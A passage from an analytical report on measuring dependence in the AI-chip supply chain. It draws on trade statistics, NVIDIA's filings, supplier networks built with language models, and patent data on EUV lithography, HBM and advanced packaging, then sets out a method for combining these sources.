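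The American share also looks too low. Haramboure and colleagues say that their measure of value added includes chip design. If design makes up about half of the chain's value, as the Boston Consulting Group estimated, and the United States has 51% of it, then American design alone should account for about a quarter of the total. Yet the study gives the United States and Japan together only about 20%, for all their activities. The estimates cover different years, but a likelier reason for the gap is that official statistics classify some fabless companies under other industries, such as wholesale trade or research.

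The calculation omits chipmaking equipment because national accounts treat machines as investments rather than inputs, so the model would show no effect if ASML stopped all deliveries. The tables also assume that buyers have no stocks and cannot switch suppliers. They are therefore better for finding which industries use a country's chips than for predicting the damage from a shortage.

Trade totals also illustrate the need to reconcile customs data. Haramboure and colleagues, using Comtrade, put semiconductor trade at $1.99 trillion in 2016. Hillrichs and Wölfl's total for 2022 is only $1.2 trillion, even though it includes equipment and materials and follows several years of growth. The higher figure probably counts many goods twice, either because they were re-exported or because both the exporting and importing countries reported them.

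### The European Commission's indicators of dependence

Governments also use customs data to decide which imports to worry about. In its 2021 review of strategic dependencies, the European Commission applied three indicators to thousands of products and classed the EU as dependent on foreign supply for those that exceeded all three thresholds.

| Indicator | Formula | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ², where each s is one non-EU country's share of the EU's imports from outside the EU | 0.4 |
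| Outside share | Imports from outside the EU / all imports, including those from other EU countries | 0.5 |
| Import-export ratio | Imports from outside the EU / total EU exports | 1 |

The concentration indicator is the HHI on a scale from 0 to 1. A single supplier with more than about 63% of imports would exceed the threshold of 0.4, since 0.63² is roughly 0.4. The import-export ratio uses exports as a rough substitute for production because detailed production figures are often missing. The assumption is that a region that exports a lot of a product could keep it at home in an emergency.

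According to the EconPol results, China accounted for about 40% of the world's logic chip imports and 14% of exports in 2022. World imports and exports have the same total in BACI, so China's import-export ratio for these chips is 40/14, or about 2.9, well above the threshold of 1. For thyristors and similar power switches, China had 8% of imports and 35% of exports, a ratio of about 0.2.

The 2.9 figure probably overstates how much China depends on foreign logic chips for its own needs. Chinese fabs sell many of their chips to Chinese electronics makers, and these sales count as neither exports nor imports. Many imported chips also leave China again inside phones and computers. A ban on chip sales to China would still stop the factories that assemble these products, but some of the lost output would have gone to foreign buyers.

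For AI chips, the bigger risk is that the ratio misses a dependence. European companies make many car controllers, which share code 854231 with AI processors. Suppose the EU imported $10 billion of AI processors and nothing else under this code, and exported $12 billion of car controllers. The ratio would be 0.8, below the threshold, so the Commission's test would not flag the code even if the EU could not make any AI processors.

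## Company filings, news and web pages: who supplies whom

To work out what would happen if one company stopped delivering, an analyst needs a list of links, each joining a supplier to a customer. Market shares, fab records and customs statistics don't provide one. CSET's figures show that American firms had 59% of the market for dry etching tools in 2024, but not which fabs bought from Lam Research and which from Applied Materials. Customs declarations name the importer, but the published statistics identify only the countries.

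Companies leave traces of these links in several public places:

- Annual reports describe a company's main suppliers and its sales by region. American accounting rules also oblige listed companies to report every customer that brings in at least 10% of revenue, though they can withhold its name.
- A few large electronics brands, such as Apple, publish lists of their suppliers, usually with factory locations but without quantities.
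- Press releases announce new contracts, joint projects and takeovers.
- Company websites mention customers and partners as references.
- Bills of lading, the receipts that carriers issue for cargo, name the sender and the recipient. American customs releases such data for sea freight, and data firms resell it. But companies can ask customs to hide their names, and most chips travel by air, for which there are no comparable public records.

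### What NVIDIA's filings reveal

NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names seven suppliers but does not give the quantity NVIDIA buys from any of them. For each of its largest customers, NVIDIA reports the share of revenue but not the name. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) gives the shares for the full year, and Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026) gives those for the latest quarter.

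| Period | NVIDIA's revenue | Direct customers with at least 10% | Their combined share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to 25 January 2026 | $216 billion | 22%, 14% | 36% |
| Quarter to 26 April 2026 | $81.6 billion | 21%, 17%, 16% | 54% |
| Quarter to 25 October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 14%, 11%, 11% | 36% |

NVIDIA's largest direct customer bought about $17 billion of products in the April quarter and about $16 billion in the October quarter, while NVIDIA's total revenue grew by 42%, so the growth came from other buyers. The percentages don't show whether the same company was the largest customer in both quarters.

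NVIDIA's three large customers in the April quarter must all be American. NVIDIA assigned 78% of that quarter's revenue to customers with headquarters in the United States, 15% to Taiwan, 6% to China and 2% to all other countries, and the smallest of the three customers accounted for 16%, more than all of Taiwan. Together, the three made up more than two-thirds of NVIDIA's revenue from American customers. This rules out Taiwanese server builders such as Hon Hai and Wistron, unless NVIDIA counts their American subsidiaries as separate customers.

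But direct customers often don't use the chips themselves. NVIDIA also sells to distributors and server makers, which sell on to "indirect" customers such as cloud companies and AI developers. A cloud company that orders through three server makers isn't listed as a direct customer, and one server maker's 16% may include chips for dozens of users. The regional figures don't show where the chips are used either. Customers based in China brought in $4.6 billion in the April quarter, although NVIDIA says it is shut out of China's market for data-centre computing. Some of that revenue could come from gaming hardware, and some from chips that Chinese computer makers build into machines for buyers elsewhere.

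NVIDIA publishes its total commitments to buy supplies and capacity, which rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $390 billion in October. The latest increase came mainly from multi-year memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). NVIDIA's three memory suppliers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, presumably have most of these contracts. The split among them is not public, so we can't tell which of the three NVIDIA depends on most.

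Suppliers' filings can help too, because a small supplier sometimes names the large customer it depends on. But reading the filings of thousands of firms by hand would take far too long.

### Extracting links from archived web pages

Köse, Diem and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models*, automated the search. They used company websites instead of filings, so they could include firms that are not listed on a stock exchange. The method has five steps:

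1. **List the firms.** They looked up known chip companies, including those in the CSET dataset, in the commercial database ORBIS to see which industry codes they had. More than 800,000 firms shared these codes. Of these, 21,245 had a description containing a word such as "wafer" or "lithography", and 8,538 had a website of their own.
2. **Collect the pages.** Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, supplied two snapshots a year from 2015 to 2025, about 170 million pages in total. TSMC was missing from the archive for technical reasons, so the team collected its press releases and news pages separately.
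3. **Discard most of them.** They kept only pages with a hyperlink to another firm on the list, limited the number of near-identical pages, and dropped firms that appeared in the archive too irregularly. A search for words such as "supply" or "partner" removed few of the remaining pages.
4. **Classify each pair of firms.** GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, read about 200,000 pages. For each, it returned a single digit that meant supply in one direction or the other, partnership, ownership in either direction, or no clear relationship. This step cost about $130.
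5. **Merge the results.** Each web domain counts as one company, so the hyperlink identifies the other firm and the team did not have to match spellings of company names. Regional sites of the same company also became one entry.

The resulting network has just over 1,300 firms across all years. The 2024 snapshot has nearly 820 firms and 3,340 links between them. Fewer than half of all the relationships are supply links. The network is not fully open, because the derived data are available only on request and repeating the first step requires an ORBIS licence.

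To measure errors, people labelled 100 of the pages and compared their answers with the model's. When the model reported a relationship, it was right 88% of the time (its precision), and it found 70% of the relationships people found (its recall). These percentages, together with the reported accuracy of 79%, imply that the model correctly found 38 relationships, reported 5 that did not exist and missed 16. With so few pages, the true precision could be from about 75% to 95%.

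The 70% is also not the share of real supply links in the network. It covers only pages that survived the third step. If a toolmaker names a customer in plain text without a hyperlink, the page never reaches the model, and most companies never mention most of their suppliers online at all. Köse and colleagues cite tax records from several countries in which a firm has 30 to 50 links on average. Their own 2024 network has about eight per firm, counting both suppliers and customers. (The tax records cover every industry, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable.)

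### How many links are missing

A comparison with S&P Capital IQ, a commercial database that draws on filings, shows the gaps more clearly. Köse and colleagues counted the supply links among the 493 firms that appear in both sources. S&P has 3,031 links and the web network has 1,692, but only 380 are in both. That is 2.3 times as many as chance would produce, given how many links each firm has, so the two sources do describe the same industry.

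Köse and colleagues regard the other 78% of the web links, which are absent from S&P, as an important contribution, but some of these links will be false. If 12% of all the web links are errors, as on the labelled pages, up to about 200 of the 1,312 links missing from S&P could be wrong, leaving over 1,000 that are probably real.

The small overlap also suggests that the two sources together miss most links. S&P has 22% of the links in the web network. If it also has 22% of all real supply links among these firms, the true total is about 13,500 (3,031 × 1,692 / 380). The two sources combined have 4,343 different links, about a third of that. This estimate is rough, but neither source can be close to complete. Both sources favour well-known relationships, which makes the overlap larger and the estimated total too low, while false links and differences in the years they cover have the opposite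 effect.

### What the network shows over time

The number of links fell from 3,373 in 2019 to 2,996 in 2022, then recovered. Köse and colleagues connect this to the pandemic and the chip shortage. They also find that NVIDIA has moved towards the centre of the network since 2022 and TSMC since 2020, as measured by betweenness, which is how often a firm lies on the shortest path between two others. New links between American and Chinese firms fell sharply in 2024 and 2025, which they attribute to export controls and trade tensions.

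NVIDIA's rise fits the other evidence about the industry, so it is a reasonable check on the method. The other trends are less certain because the network records what companies publish, and publishing habits change. World chip sales rose in 2021 and 2022, so fewer links did not mean less trade. TSMC's position depends on pages that the team collected differently from other companies' pages. The three largest American toolmakers still had nearly $19 billion of revenue from China in fiscal 2025. If American and Chinese firms have become reluctant to advertise each other as partners, links between them would disappear from the web even where sales continue.

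Filings remain useful for checking the study's claims. Köse and colleagues call TSMC the only manufacturer of NVIDIA's chips, but NVIDIA's annual report also lists Samsung as a foundry.

### A larger commercial network

*Predicting the Financial Impact of Supply Chain Risk* (Hur and Samtani, 2026) uses data from LSEG, the financial data company that owns the London Stock Exchange. It starts with 3,450 listed companies in chip-related industries and adds their suppliers, customers and owners. The resulting network has 15,186 companies and 33,725 links. Of these links, 27,926 are supply links, 4,503 record ownership, and 1,296 connect a company to the country of its headquarters.

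| Network | Companies | Supply links | Supply links per company | How it begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Köse and colleagues, web pages | 999 | 3,407 | 3.4 | Chip firms with a website |
| S&P Capital IQ, chip-related industries | 17,997 | 48,671 | 2.7 | Firms in nine industries |
| Hur and Samtani, LSEG | 15,186 | 27,926 | 1.8 | Listed chip firms |

The LSEG network has 15 times as many companies as the web network but only about eight times as many supply links, probably because it grows outward from listed firms. A chemical company that supplies a listed chipmaker gets an entry, but its own suppliers do not unless they also deal with a listed firm. The LSEG network is therefore better for finding the direct partners of a large listed company, but less suitable for tracing a chain from an AI chip back to a raw material. It also gives a confidence score and an evidence count for each link,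 which the web network lacks.

Hur and Samtani used the network to predict companies' revenue one quarter ahead. Their model's average error was $174 million, compared with $228 million for the best model without supplier links. But a simpler way of adding the links raised the error to $246 million, and the results come from single runs on 116 firms. They are therefore only weak evidence that knowing the links improves forecasts.

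### Company reports and the European risk matrix

Filings can also show what companies worry about. The Industrial Alliance on Processors and Semiconductor Technologies, which brings together European governments, the European Commission and chip companies, keeps a "chance-and-risk matrix". It plots each risk or opportunity by its estimated impact in millions of euros and the resources needed to deal with it. *A Systematic Approach to Constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Salkić, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline built to supply the matrix with entries.

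Researchers searched for recent reports from Intel, Infineon, Texas Instruments, the French gas supplier Air Liquide and the German wafer maker Siltronic. OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted risks and opportunities from the reports and sorted them into 180 categories. The pipeline then merged similar items and ranked the remaining 76,207 by category, date, links to past events, and relevance to chips and to Europe. Trade restrictions ranked among the top risks for all five companies.

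A second language model checked 500 of the items and judged 76% fully valid and 17% partly valid. The 37 invalid items all came from documents about a different company. The rankings are less convincing. Their average correlation with a human expert's rankings was 0.55 for risks and 0.72 for opportunities, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but the expert could see the pipeline's scores while ranking. The formula also gives geopolitical risks extra weight, which helps trade restrictions reach the top. The final charts show urgency instead of the resources that the alliance's matrix requires, and they use scores from 1 to 10 instead of euros.

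The pipeline saves reading time and can point an official to the page where a company describes a problem. It can't find a dependence that the company doesn't know about or prefers not to mention.

### Errors that a larger corpus would not fix

Listed companies have to publish reports and private ones mostly don't, so all of these networks overrepresent large listed firms. Language also skews coverage. Salkić and colleagues extracted only 3,787 items for Air Liquide, compared with 23,594 for Intel, because Air Liquide publishes mainly in French and the pipeline reads only English. The search words that Köse and colleagues list are English too. Japanese materials makers and Chinese toolmakers, which are very important to this supply chain, are probably among the firms with the most missing links.

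Companies announce new customers but seldom announce that they have lost one. An old press release can stay online for years and produce the same supply link in every snapshot. In the tax records that Köse and colleagues cite, around 55% of links change from one year to the next, so a link based on a five-year-old page may well have ended. S&P's data go back to 1996, so pooling all years makes the problem worse.

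Links also omit the volume of trade, so TSMC's production of NVIDIA's processors counts the same as a one-off order for test equipment. Centrality measures such as betweenness can therefore make a company with many minor partners look more important than the only supplier of a critical part.

### How one missing link hides a common dependence

Suppose a chip designer called Ash buys half of its packaging substrates from Brook and half from Cove. Brook and Cove both buy all their insulating film from Dale, a second-tier supplier, meaning one that supplies Ash's suppliers but not Ash itself. Dale lists Brook as a customer on its website, but neither Dale nor Cove has mentioned the other in public.

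| Company that stops deliveries | Ash's loss according to public data | Ash's actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Brook | 50% of substrates | 50% |
| Cove | 50% of substrates | 50% |
| Dale | 50% of substrates | 100% |

If Dale stopped delivering, Ash would lose all its supply once stocks ran out. Buying more from Cove as a precaution would not help. The public map makes Ash seem safe from any single failure because it suggests that Cove could keep delivering without Dale.

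An outsider has to know all four links to see the problem. If a map has a one-in-three chance of including each real link, roughly the estimate for S&P and the web network combined, its chance of including all four is (1/3)⁴, or about 1%. If the chance for each link is 70%, the chance of including all four is still only 24%. Ash knows its own suppliers and needs only the other two links, so its chances are 11% and 49%. These figures assume that links go missing independently. In practice, both links to Dale are likely to be missing if Dale is a small private company.

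Market-share data can fill part of this gap. If Dale has nearly all of the world market for the film, an analyst can assume that Cove depends on Dale even if no public record links them. When an input has few makers, it is safer to treat every user as dependent on them until there is evidence of an alternative.

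## Patents: who holds the know-how

A company that has not yet sold a product won't appear in data on market share, exports or customers, but it may already have patents. A patent lets its owner forbid others to use an invention, normally for 20 years according to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO). In return, the owner must describe the invention publicly. Patents can therefore show who is working on a technology years before sales figures do, but they don't show that the owner can manufacture anything.

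### What a patent record contains

A patent record lists the applicant, usually a company, and the inventors, often with their addresses. It also has a filing date, an abstract, codes for the type of technology, citations of earlier patents and research, and claims, which set out what the owner can stop others from doing.

Suppose a Japanese firm applies for a patent on a new photoresist in Tokyo in March 2023, and in the United States and China a year later. The later applications name the first as their "priority", and all three form one patent family, which represents one invention. Patent offices usually publish an application about 18 months after the first filing, so outsiders would read about the photoresist in September 2024. As of October 2026, applications for most inventions first filed since April 2025 are still unpublished.

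### Choosing a source and the right classes

The usual source for a country's share of the world's patents is PATSTAT, the European Patent Office's worldwide database. It has more than 100 million applications in over 50 million families, according to *Economic complexity and the sustainability transition* (2023), but many records contain little information about where the inventors or applicants are. Science-Metrix's *Patent and trademark indicators for the Science and Engineering Indicators 2026* (2026) also lists known problems with some national offices' records. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) publishes free data on American patents, which are useful for studying who wants protection in the American market. Google's free patent dataset covers many countries and is convenient for searching text.

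The next step is to choose the classification codes for a stage, which have just changed. Chip patents used to be in subclass H01L. WIPO (2024) listed transistors, light sensors and LEDs there, but WIPO (2025) kept only manufacturing, structural details and assemblies. In January 2026, manufacturing processes got a new subclass, H10P, and packaging and wiring got another, H10W. A search over several years needs both old and new codes, because a script that counts only H01L could show a false collapse in chip patenting.

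The USPTO's *CPC Definition* (2026) for H10P also refers to related classes outside H10P, and Patent Classification Explorer's *H10P Generic Processes or Apparatus for the Manufacture or Treatment of Devices* lists some of the H10P group numbers.

| Stage or input | Current codes | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | G03F; H10P for masks formed on the wafer | G03F also covers photoresist and photomasks |
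| Deposition | H10P 14; C23C 14 and 16 | C23C covers coatings on any object |
| Polishing | H10P; B24B for machines; C09G 1 for slurries | B24B covers polishing of any material |
| Packaging | H10W, with direct bonding in H10W 80 | Some wafer bonding is in H10P 10 |
| Design software | G06F 30, especially 30/30 for circuits | G06F 30 also covers design software for other products |

General classes such as C23C are useful only when combined with a chip class or search words. Class H10 as a whole is also too broad, because it includes many applications from screen makers. Its most active applicant is Samsung Display, with 21,044 applications, ahead of Samsung Electronics with 14,774 and LG Display with 9,454, according to Patent Classification Explorer's *H10P 72/00*.

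### Families, owners and weights

Analysts group patent applications into families so that an invention filed in five countries counts once. A "simple" family contains applications with exactly the same priorities, while the broader INPADOC family also includes applications that share only some of them.

The next step is to assign each patent family to an owner, which is difficult because companies change names and file through subsidiaries. For example, the American company Ziptronix developed an important set of patents on hybrid bonding, which joins chips directly without solder bumps. Later owners changed its name to Invensas Bonding Technologies, and the parent company was called Xperi before it became Adeia. Counting patents by company name could split this one portfolio among four companies.

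A plain count also gives a trivial improvement the same weight as a breakthrough, so many studies weight families by citations. The US National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators* (2026) calculates the percentage of a country's patents that are among the 1% most cited worldwide in the same field and year, so a score of 1 is average. Belgium, Canada and Finland scored above 4 for chip patents granted in 2021. Belgium's score probably owes much to imec, a research centre that develops processes for chipmakers but does not mass-produce chips. Citations take time to accumulate, so the Board waits at least three years before calculating a score.

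Another option is to count only inventions that the owner thought worth protecting abroad, by requiring applications at two or more patent offices. *Mapping Complex Technologies via Science-Technology Linkages* (2022), a study of neurotechnology, used a looser rule and kept every patent family with an application at one of the five largest offices. China's office is one of the five, so that rule does not exclude inventions filed only in China.

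But foreign filing also depends on politics. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares technologies affected by US-China tensions with other technologies. Its estimates imply that, relative to the other technologies, Chinese patent applications in the affected fields fell by about a third in the United States and about 12% in Europe. A measure based on American filings would count this as a decline in Chinese invention.

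*Which companies are ahead in frontier innovation on critical technologies* (García-Herrero, Krystyanczuk and Schindowski, 2025) takes a third approach, using a language model to find "radical novelties" among patents from 2019 to 2023. These are inventions that had no precedent in patents granted since 1979 and that at least five later patents repeated. Only 0.29% of patents from SMIC, China's largest foundry, qualified, compared with 18.58% for TCL, a Chinese maker of screens and televisions. ASML did not make the top ten. The measure leaves out gradual improvement, as García-Herrero and colleagues acknowledge. Much of the progress in chipmaking is gradual, so the measure is a poor guide to who can make advanced chips.

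### EUV lithography: one seller, many patent owners

ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines (VerWey 2024, *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*), so the Netherlands has 100% of sales when they are counted by the seller's headquarters. The country's share of patents is much smaller.

PatSnap, which sells patent-search software, counts 10,643 patent families related to EUV. ASML has the most, narrowly ahead of TSMC, followed by Nikon, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Carl Zeiss SMT. These five have 48% of the families held by the hundred largest filers. As the largest of the five, ASML must have at least a fifth of that 48%, or 9.6%, and because TSMC is so close behind, ASML cannot have much more than half, or 24%. If few other Dutch companies file EUV patents, the Dutch share of the hundred filers' families is roughly 10% to 24%.

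Much of the gap arises because the search includes patents from firms that use EUV machines, such as TSMC, and from firms that make related materials and parts, such as Shin-Etsu (photoresist) and Zeiss (ASML's optics). CSET's *Key Takeaways for “Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography”* says ASML reportedly makes only 15% of its EUV tools in-house, so a good part of the know-how belongs to other firms. EUV also took decades to develop, and the first commercial electronics made with it appeared in 2019, so the patents include work by companies that never brought a machine to market. Nikon, for example, is in the top five but sells no EUV machines. ASML also has little reason to publish everything it knows about assembling and adjusting its machines, since a competitor could not easily learn this by taking one apart.

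Patent rankings also depend on the search used, so they are hard to interpret without the exact query. Another PatSnap search finds 5,947 EUV families and puts TSMC first by a wide margin, with Intel and IBM also ahead of ASML. PatSnap's *Extreme Ultraviolet Source Patent Landscape 2026* covers only the light source and finds 631 families, led by Zeiss, ASML and Canon.

### Advanced packaging and HBM

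A study of advanced packaging by the data company LexisNexis covered 37,779 patent families active on 20 July 2023, according to SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry website. TSMC had 2,946 patents, Samsung 2,404 and Intel 1,434 (The Star, *TSMC leads in advanced chip packaging wars, LexisNexis patent data says*, 2023). If these counts are also of families, the three companies together had only 18% of the total. They also ranked highest for quality, which LexisNexis measured partly by citations from other companies. All three do advanced packaging on a large scale, so patent holdings roughly match production at this stage.

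South Korea leads the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but ranks second in HBM patent filings. In the second quarter of 2025, SK Hynix had 62% of the market, Micron 21% and Samsung 17%, according to SemiMedia's *Samsung set to capture over 30% of HBM market share in 2025* (2025), so firms headquartered in South Korea held 79%. The patent ranking comes from a study by the Korea Institute of Intellectual Property Promotion, described in TrendForce's *South Korea’s HBM Lead Reportedly Under Strain* (2025), which also found that the impact of South Korea's HBM patents was close to the world average.

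The same study finds that foreign companies hold most of the key patents on hybrid bonding, which it forecast would enter mass production for HBM around 2026. TSMC had the largest share of American patents with high quality ratings, followed by Samsung, Micron and IBM. An older count by the French firm KnowMade, reported by TrendForce, covers filings up to about the start of 2024 and lists 119 patents for China's YMTC, 83 for Samsung and only 11 for SK Hynix. SK Hynix could lead the HBM market with so few because HBM makers had so far joined their chips by other methods. YMTC had no share of HBM sales, and its patents cover the bonding method it uses to make NAND memory.

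Patents are a better guide to who may have to pay whom than to who can make chips. Adeia owns some of the basic hybrid bonding patents and earns its money from licences. TrendForce's *NPE Patent Trolls Reportedly Turn Up Pressure on Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) describes other companies that buy patents and enforce them against makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) without doing any research or manufacturing. Such owners can raise the cost of a chip without adding to anyone's capacity to make it.

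### China's share of patents and its share of sales

China's share of chip patents depends heavily on what one counts. The table's first two rows come from an EconPol Europe study reported in Evertiq's *Europe losing ground in semiconductor research* (2026), and the last row comes from the EPO's *Demand for European patents in 2025 exceeded 200 000 for first time*.

| Source | What it counts | Result |
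|---|---|---|
| Evertiq | 2.5 million applications worldwide, 2000–2021 | Japan 35%, US 18%, South Korea 15%, Taiwan 9%, China 7% |
| Evertiq | The same, 2019–2021 only | China 17.6%, up from 0.8% in 2001–2003 |
| National Science Board | About 44,000 families granted worldwide in 2024 | China 48%, South Korea 16%, Japan 16% |
| National Science Board | Chip patents granted by the USPTO in 2024 | Japan, South Korea and Taiwan together over half |
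| EPO | Chip applications at the European Patent Office in 2025 | European applicants first, American second |

China's share grew between the periods, but part of the difference between 17.6% and 48% comes from how the two sources count patents. EconPol counts applications, so a Japanese invention filed in five countries counts five times, while a Chinese invention filed only at home counts once. The Board counts each invention once.

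China's 48% is far above its share of sales. All countries outside the United States together had 46.6% of world chip sales in 2025, and China had roughly 8.5% of equipment sales, by the earlier estimate. The Board's category covers chip technology in general rather than a single stage, but the gap would still be large for any stage within equipment.

Domestic-only filing is probably the largest reason. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) reports that only 1% of all Chinese patents belong to families that also include an American or European filing. The figure for chips is probably higher, because chip companies compete internationally. If it were 10%, and 50% of other countries' chip families included a foreign filing, China would have 2,100 of 13,600 internationally filed families, or about 15%. The 10% and 50% are invented, but they show how much counting only internationally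 filed families can change China's share.

Subsidy programmes had inflated the number of patents filed only in China, so García-Herrero and colleagues left those patents out. The Board counts only granted patents, which excludes rejected applications, but a subsidy can also encourage a company to patent a small improvement that passes examination.

Secrecy could distort the comparison in either direction. Established chipmakers keep much of their process knowledge secret, so their patent share understates their know-how. But García-Herrero and colleagues note that some Chinese firms may also avoid patenting their progress for fear of American sanctions.

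Some of the gap is a matter of time, since new products gain market share slowly and some Chinese patents granted in 2024 may lead to sales later. If they do, China's market share should rise in the same narrow fields where its patents have grown, which is worth checking in each one.

The two shares also use different rules for assigning a country. The Board assigns each invention to the country where its inventor lives, so an invention made in an American company's Shanghai laboratory counts as Chinese, while the company's sales count as American.

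### Early signs, partners and foreign research

Patents are most useful for spotting entrants. YMTC's bonding patents, for example, show that a Chinese company has relevant experience in a method that HBM makers are only beginning to adopt. García-Herrero and colleagues also find unusually high shares of radical novelties at YMTC (11.38%) and at CXMT (6.12%), a Chinese maker of DRAM. Large established companies rarely exceed 1%. An analyst who sees such a signal should next look for test production, equipment orders and customers.

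Patent filings can give a very early signal of who holds the know-how. Korean applicants filed 395 applications for ferroelectric devices, a possible component of future AI memory, between 2012 and 2023. That was 43.1% of the total at the five largest patent offices, according to Financial News' *Korea Ranks First Worldwide in Patent Applications for Next-Generation AI Memory* (2026). The total was therefore only about 900 applications in twelve years, so one company's change of plan could alter the ranking.

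Inventors' names and addresses reveal partnerships that companies may never announce. If engineers from a toolmaker and a chipmaker appear on the same patent, the two companies have probably developed something together. EconPol finds little joint patenting between Europe and Asia, even though Asia's share of chip patents has grown.

Patents' citations of research papers can show which countries' science an industry relies on, but this is hard to do for Chinese patents, which don't cite papers in a standard way. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* instead translates the titles and abstracts of 6.7 million patents and matches their scientific phrases to earlier papers. It concludes that China increasingly relies on its own science, though its data cover all technologies, not just semiconductors, and a shared phrase does not prove that the inventors had read the paper. Ostertag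 (2026), in *Chinese Patents in Several Critical Technologies Are Closer to the Scientific Frontier*, summarises a working paper by Lerner and colleagues that finds Chinese patents closer than American ones to recent science in several fields. Applied to one stage of chip production, these methods could show whether cutting off research contacts would slow a country down, but not whether its fabs can already do without foreign machines.

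## Joining the sources into one map of an AI chip

Market shares, fab records, customs codes, company links and patents all divide the industry differently, so combining them requires one list of stages and a record of how well each source fits it. NVIDIA's Rubin, the AI chip in its Vera Rubin systems, is a suitable example because it is current and NVIDIA names many of its suppliers. The map covers a single Rubin package and leaves out the rest of the machine. According to *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (LaRocca, 2026), an AI server rack contains more than 4,500 packaged chips. A shortage of one cheap power chip could therefore delay a rack even if the supply of everything on the map were secure.

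### A common list of stages

The OECD's 2024 taxonomy is an obvious candidate because it is meant to make governments' data comparable, but it classifies only chips and fabs, so it has no category for design software or photoresist. Its guiding principles also exclude any area without available data, which is sensible for a statistical database. A map of control, however, needs a row for every vital input, even one whose market shares nobody publishes, because readers may take a missing row to mean there is no risk.

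The OECD's *Mapping the semiconductor value chain* (2025) is closer to what is needed, because it covers each segment of the chain with its companies, inputs and datasets. For a single AI chip, the simplest solution is to take the rows from CSET's list of inputs, keep those that Rubin needs, and use the OECD taxonomy only to label kinds of chip and fab. The rest of the procedure is as follows:

1. **Link the codes.** For each row, note the matching customs codes, patent classes and CSET inputs, and whether each covers more or less than the row does.
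2. **Match the firms.** Replace each company name with a legal entity, then with its ultimate parent on the date of the figure. The free register of Legal Entity Identifiers lists many parents. Siemens EDA, for example, was the American company Mentor Graphics until Siemens of Germany bought it in 2017.
3. **Write out what the share is a share of.** Yole Group's *Semiconductor Industry 2025* measures the capacity of China's foundries against two different totals: it comes to 112% of the country's demand for electronics but 71% of its electronics assembly. "China's self-sufficiency" could mean either.
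4. **Date the figure.** Record the period it describes as well as the day of publication.
5. **Grade it.** "High" means that the figure has a date and a definition and passes a check against other numbers. "Medium" means that it rests on one estimate or on an inference. "Low" means that only the leading firms are known, or that the year or unit is missing.
6. **Apply a rule for conflicts.** Figures that measure different things go in different cells. Otherwise, a newer figure replaces an older one from the same series, and a figure with a published numerator and total takes precedence over one without. If that doesn't settle the matter, the cell holds a range. Articles that repeat the same estimate count as one source.

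It is best to write the conflict rule before collecting the figures, or the analyst may end up choosing whichever number suits the argument.

The first step has a discouraging result for AI chips:

| Row | Customs code | Patent class | What else the codes cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | None | G06F 30 | Design software for other products |
| Wafers | 3818 | C30B | Solar wafers; crystals of every kind |
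| Photoresists | 3707 | G03F | Printer toner; lithography machines |
| Tungsten | 8101 | None | Tungsten for wire and tools |
| Logic dies | 854231 | H10D | Every processor, controller and transistor |
| HBM | 854232 | H10B | All other memory |
| Advanced packaging | None | H10W | Ordinary packaging |
| Substrates | 8534 | H05K | All printed circuit boards |

Every customs or patent code covers more than the row of the map it is matched to, so neither customs records nor patents can give that row's market shares. They can show where to look and whether a share is plausible, but the shares have to come from market researchers and company accounts.

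### One entry, checked

TSMC had 72.5% of the world foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The Tribune took the figure from Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), which took it from TrendForce, so the three count as one source. Both articles call the market "pure-play", a term for foundries that make no chips of their own, but that label is wrong because the ranking includes Samsung, which makes its own chips.

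TSMC's share is consistent with the sales figures. The ten largest foundries had sales of $53.49 billion, or 96.5% of the market, which implies a total market of $55.4 billion. TSMC's $40.20 billion is 72.5% of that.

The 11.5% rise in the top ten's sales reported in the same Tribune article is almost certainly growth from the previous quarter, not from a year earlier as the article says. Year-on-year growth of 11.5% would put sales at $48 billion in the second quarter of 2025, but they were only $45.1 billion in the third quarter of that year and $46.3 billion in the fourth, according to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026).

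Taiwan's share is the company's 72.5% plus the shares of the other Taiwanese foundries. UMC had 3.9%, and two smaller foundries, VIS and PSMC, had about 0.8% each at the end of 2025. The total is about 78%, which agrees with *Taiwan at the Core* (2026) by Tung, Taiwan's representative in Singapore, which puts Taiwan's share at "over 78%".

### Two shares for the same year

Two estimates of the American share of chip sales in 2024 conflict, even though both appear to count revenue by headquarters. The SIA gives 50.4%, as Converge Digest's *U.S. Semi Industry Sets Sights on $701B Market with Historic Reinvestments* reports, while Yole Group gives 56%.

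The SIA's figure is based on American companies' chip sales of $318 billion, out of a world total of $630.5 billion. To reach 56%, Yole would have to count about $80 billion more in American sales or leave out about $63 billion in foreign sales. Yole may include chips that system firms such as Apple design for their own products, or exclude some cheap components that Japanese and European firms sell.

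Under the conflict rule, the map uses the SIA's series because its numerator and total are public, and keeps Yole's 56% in the notes. The choice does not change which country leads, but it does change the trend. The SIA puts the American share for 2025 at 53.4%, up 3 points from its 2024 figure, whereas comparing that 53.4% with Yole's 56% would show a decline.

### Design, software and licensed designs

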